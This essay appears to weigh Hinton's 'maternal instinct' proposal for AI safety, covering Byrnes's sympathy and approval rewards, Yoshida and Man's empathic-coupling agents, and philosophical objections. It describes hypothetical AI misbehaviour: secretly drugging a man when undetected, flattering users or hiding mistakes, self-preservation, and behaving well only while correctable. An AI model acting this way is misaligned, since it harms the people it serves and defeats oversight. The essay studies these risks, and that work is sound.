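A defender of Hinton's proposal could drop the word "maternal" without abandoning the idea. Fathers, grandmothers and older siblings also look after human children, and they are arguably a better model because some of them care for children who aren't their own. However, their help varies with circumstances, so it is harder to claim that an instinct guarantees care.

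Boran prefers governance and accountability to AI mothers. Hinton asked for some of both in his testimony. He told the senators that companies should have to test chatbots rigorously before release and publish the results, and that governments should fund research on the longer-term danger.

### Sympathy and approval as designed rewards

Steven Byrnes's *Social drives 1* presents the study of human sympathy and approval rewards as a possible source of tools for making AI safe. He has in mind a brain-like machine that would keep learning from rewards for as long as it ran.

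Such a machine would have a reward function, which rates events as good or bad, and it would learn its desires from the rewards. If it regularly received a reward just after thinking of a plan to cheer someone up, it would come to want that person to be cheerful. Byrnes stresses that a desire lasts only while rewards continue to support it. A machine that disliked damage to itself might at first dislike damage to people too, because the two look alike, but it would soon learn that damage to people did not reduce its reward. The designers would therefore have to make the reward function itself respond to how other people seem to feel.

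The machine would also have to respond to thoughts about people who are out of sight. Otherwise it could end its discomfort by turning its camera away.

Byrnes thinks something like this happens in people, even though their sympathy extends to those they can't see. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to them, so they have a motive to help but also a motive to stop noticing. They can avoid thinking about someone who is suffering, stop seeing them as a person, treat them as an enemy, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter. He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention. Part of his explanation is that they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it. Anxiety can also hold their attention, and love and an interest in other people may help. A machine given only sympathy would lack these other reasons to keep paying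 attention.

Sympathy can also be too strong. It gives a person some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy man's drink against his wishes. In Byrnes's account, the wish for approval usually prevents this. Suppose a machine assigns a value of 0.6 to the man's improved mood and −0.8 to the thought of his anger at being drugged. The total is −0.2, so the machine leaves his drink alone. But if it is confident that he will never find out, and therefore assigns only −0.3 to his imagined anger, the total is +0.3 and it drugs him.

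A machine that seeks approval might flatter people or hide a mistake, since either can earn as much approval as helping them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that training on users' ratings can readily produce flattery. Sympathy might restrain the machine if it could foresee that its flattery would hurt someone later, but Byrnes warns that sympathy can also lead it to make a person feel better now even if that leaves them worse off afterwards.

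People could also exploit a sympathetic machine. Byrnes points out that if you care how I feel, I can influence you by what I feel or pretend to feel. A cuckoo chick similarly gets fed by displaying hunger to a bird whose parental behaviour responds to the display.

Nobody has found the circuit that Byrnes describes, so engineers have nothing to copy. They would have to decide how the machine recognises a person, since human sympathy extends to teddy bears and has often excluded slaves. They would also have to choose the strength of each reward and decide whether anyone could count as an enemy. In people, someone's importance to us multiplies how strongly we respond to their feelings. If a machine worked the same way, and a user in conversation counted for 0.5 and a stranger it never met for 0.01, it would weigh one annoyed user as heavily as 50 equally unhappy strangers.

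### Agents that share one another's needs

Other researchers start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their temperature, energy and so on within limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's view that a robot concerned with its own survival would discover basic goals and values for itself. But such a robot need not care about anyone else, and Hinton fears just this kind of machine, one that tries to preserve itself.

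In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Man studied what would make agents of this kind help each other. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents, rewarding them for keeping their own internal states in balance. They based the simplest simulation on a behavioural experiment. Some agents had information only about themselves. Others could also observe their partner's internal state, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. In a third condition, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, which they call affective empathy.

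Agents helped only in the third arrangement. An agent that could see its partner's need but didn't share it was no more likely to help than one that couldn't see it.

Suppose that giving away some food reduces the partner's need by 3 and lowers the giver's own reward by 1. If a fraction h of the partner's need is added to the giver's own, giving changes the giver's reward by 3h − 1, so it raises the reward when h is more than one third. This condition is Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness. When h is zero, giving only lowers the giver's reward, even if the giver can clearly see that its partner is hungry.

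The result therefore follows largely from how the researchers defined the rewards. It is still useful because it separates knowing about a need from being moved by it, much as a psychopath may recognise fear in a face without caring. But an agent without coupling might also learn to help if its partner could help it in return.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the work to a more realistic case, in which agents see only their partner's outward expressions. The agents began to help as they got better at inferring their partner's needs. They could use their own expressions as a guide because the two agents were similar. A machine has no tears or hunger to compare with ours, so it would have to learn what human expressions mean in some other way, probably from human language and behaviour.

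### Whether care needs a body or feeling

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks Hinton's proposal fails. As Boran reports his argument, a human mother's care depends on body chemistry and brain processes that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring.

The prairie voles that bonded and looked after their pups without working oxytocin receptors give Hinton's defenders only limited support, because they still had the rest of a mammal's chemistry. Yoshida and Man's agents come closer to showing that care can do without chemistry, since their "bodies" were just numbers. Yoshida and Man could even have rewarded an agent for its partner's state without giving it needs of its own. If care means only being moved to meet another's needs, it doesn't seem to require a body.

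*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that machines lack more than biochemistry. Simulated emotions often serve some further purpose, whereas a mother's care does not. This objection matters more for safety, because a machine that cares for a further purpose may stop when caring no longer serves it. But the difference lies in the machine's ultimate goal, and a machine could in principle pursue a person's welfare for its own sake without feeling anything.

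Hinton thinks machines can have experiences. Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, reports his view that AI is already conscious, and adds that much of the scientific community disagrees. In the December interview, Hinton argued that people misunderstand the phrase "subjective experience". On his account, if he drank too much and reported seeing pink elephants, he would be saying what would have to be in front of him for his senses to be accurate, rather than describing objects in an inner theatre. A chatbot with a faulty camera could make the same sort of report.

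Even if he is right about perception, this doesn't give machines the kind of feeling Thagard has in mind. A chatbot could report that its camera image was misleading without caring about anything, including whether a person was in pain. If care did require real distress, machines that care would suffer whenever people do, which would be a reason not to build them.

### Whether caring behaviour is enough

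Behaviour may matter most to the person who needs help. A patient is better off with a nurse who feels nothing but always comes when called than with a tender one who doesn't come. In the Bucharest study, boys whose carers had responded readily to distress later showed fewer callous traits, and the carers' warmth didn't explain the link.

Behaviour is a less reliable guide to what a machine will do with much more power. As with norms, tests may not distinguish a machine that cares about people from one that cares about its score. The two may behave differently only when neglecting people would raise the score and nobody can correct the machine. So developers would need to know why a machine behaves well, even if they never settle whether it feels anything.

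### Whether present methods can produce either

Current training can produce considerate behaviour. Anthropic's researchers, for example, greatly reduced models' misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas by training them to give ethical advice. It is much less clear whether such training also produces lasting concern for people. In Byrnes's terms, human ratings resemble approval more than sympathy, because they record whether a person liked an answer rather than how the person's life went afterwards.

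Hinton also told the senators that people can easily undo the training that stops chatbots saying inappropriate things, particularly when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This is a problem for his own proposal, because if developers instilled care by the same means, anyone with the weights might be able to train it out again, even if the machine wanted to keep its maternal instinct.

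Researchers could use simulations like Yoshida and Man's to begin studying whether care lasts. They could let an agent that shares its partner's hunger accept a small loss to break the connection. An agent motivated only to end its own discomfort should accept the loss and let its partner starve. If researchers could train agents to keep the connection even when it left them worse off, those agents would be a simple version of the mother who refuses earplugs that would block out her baby's crying.
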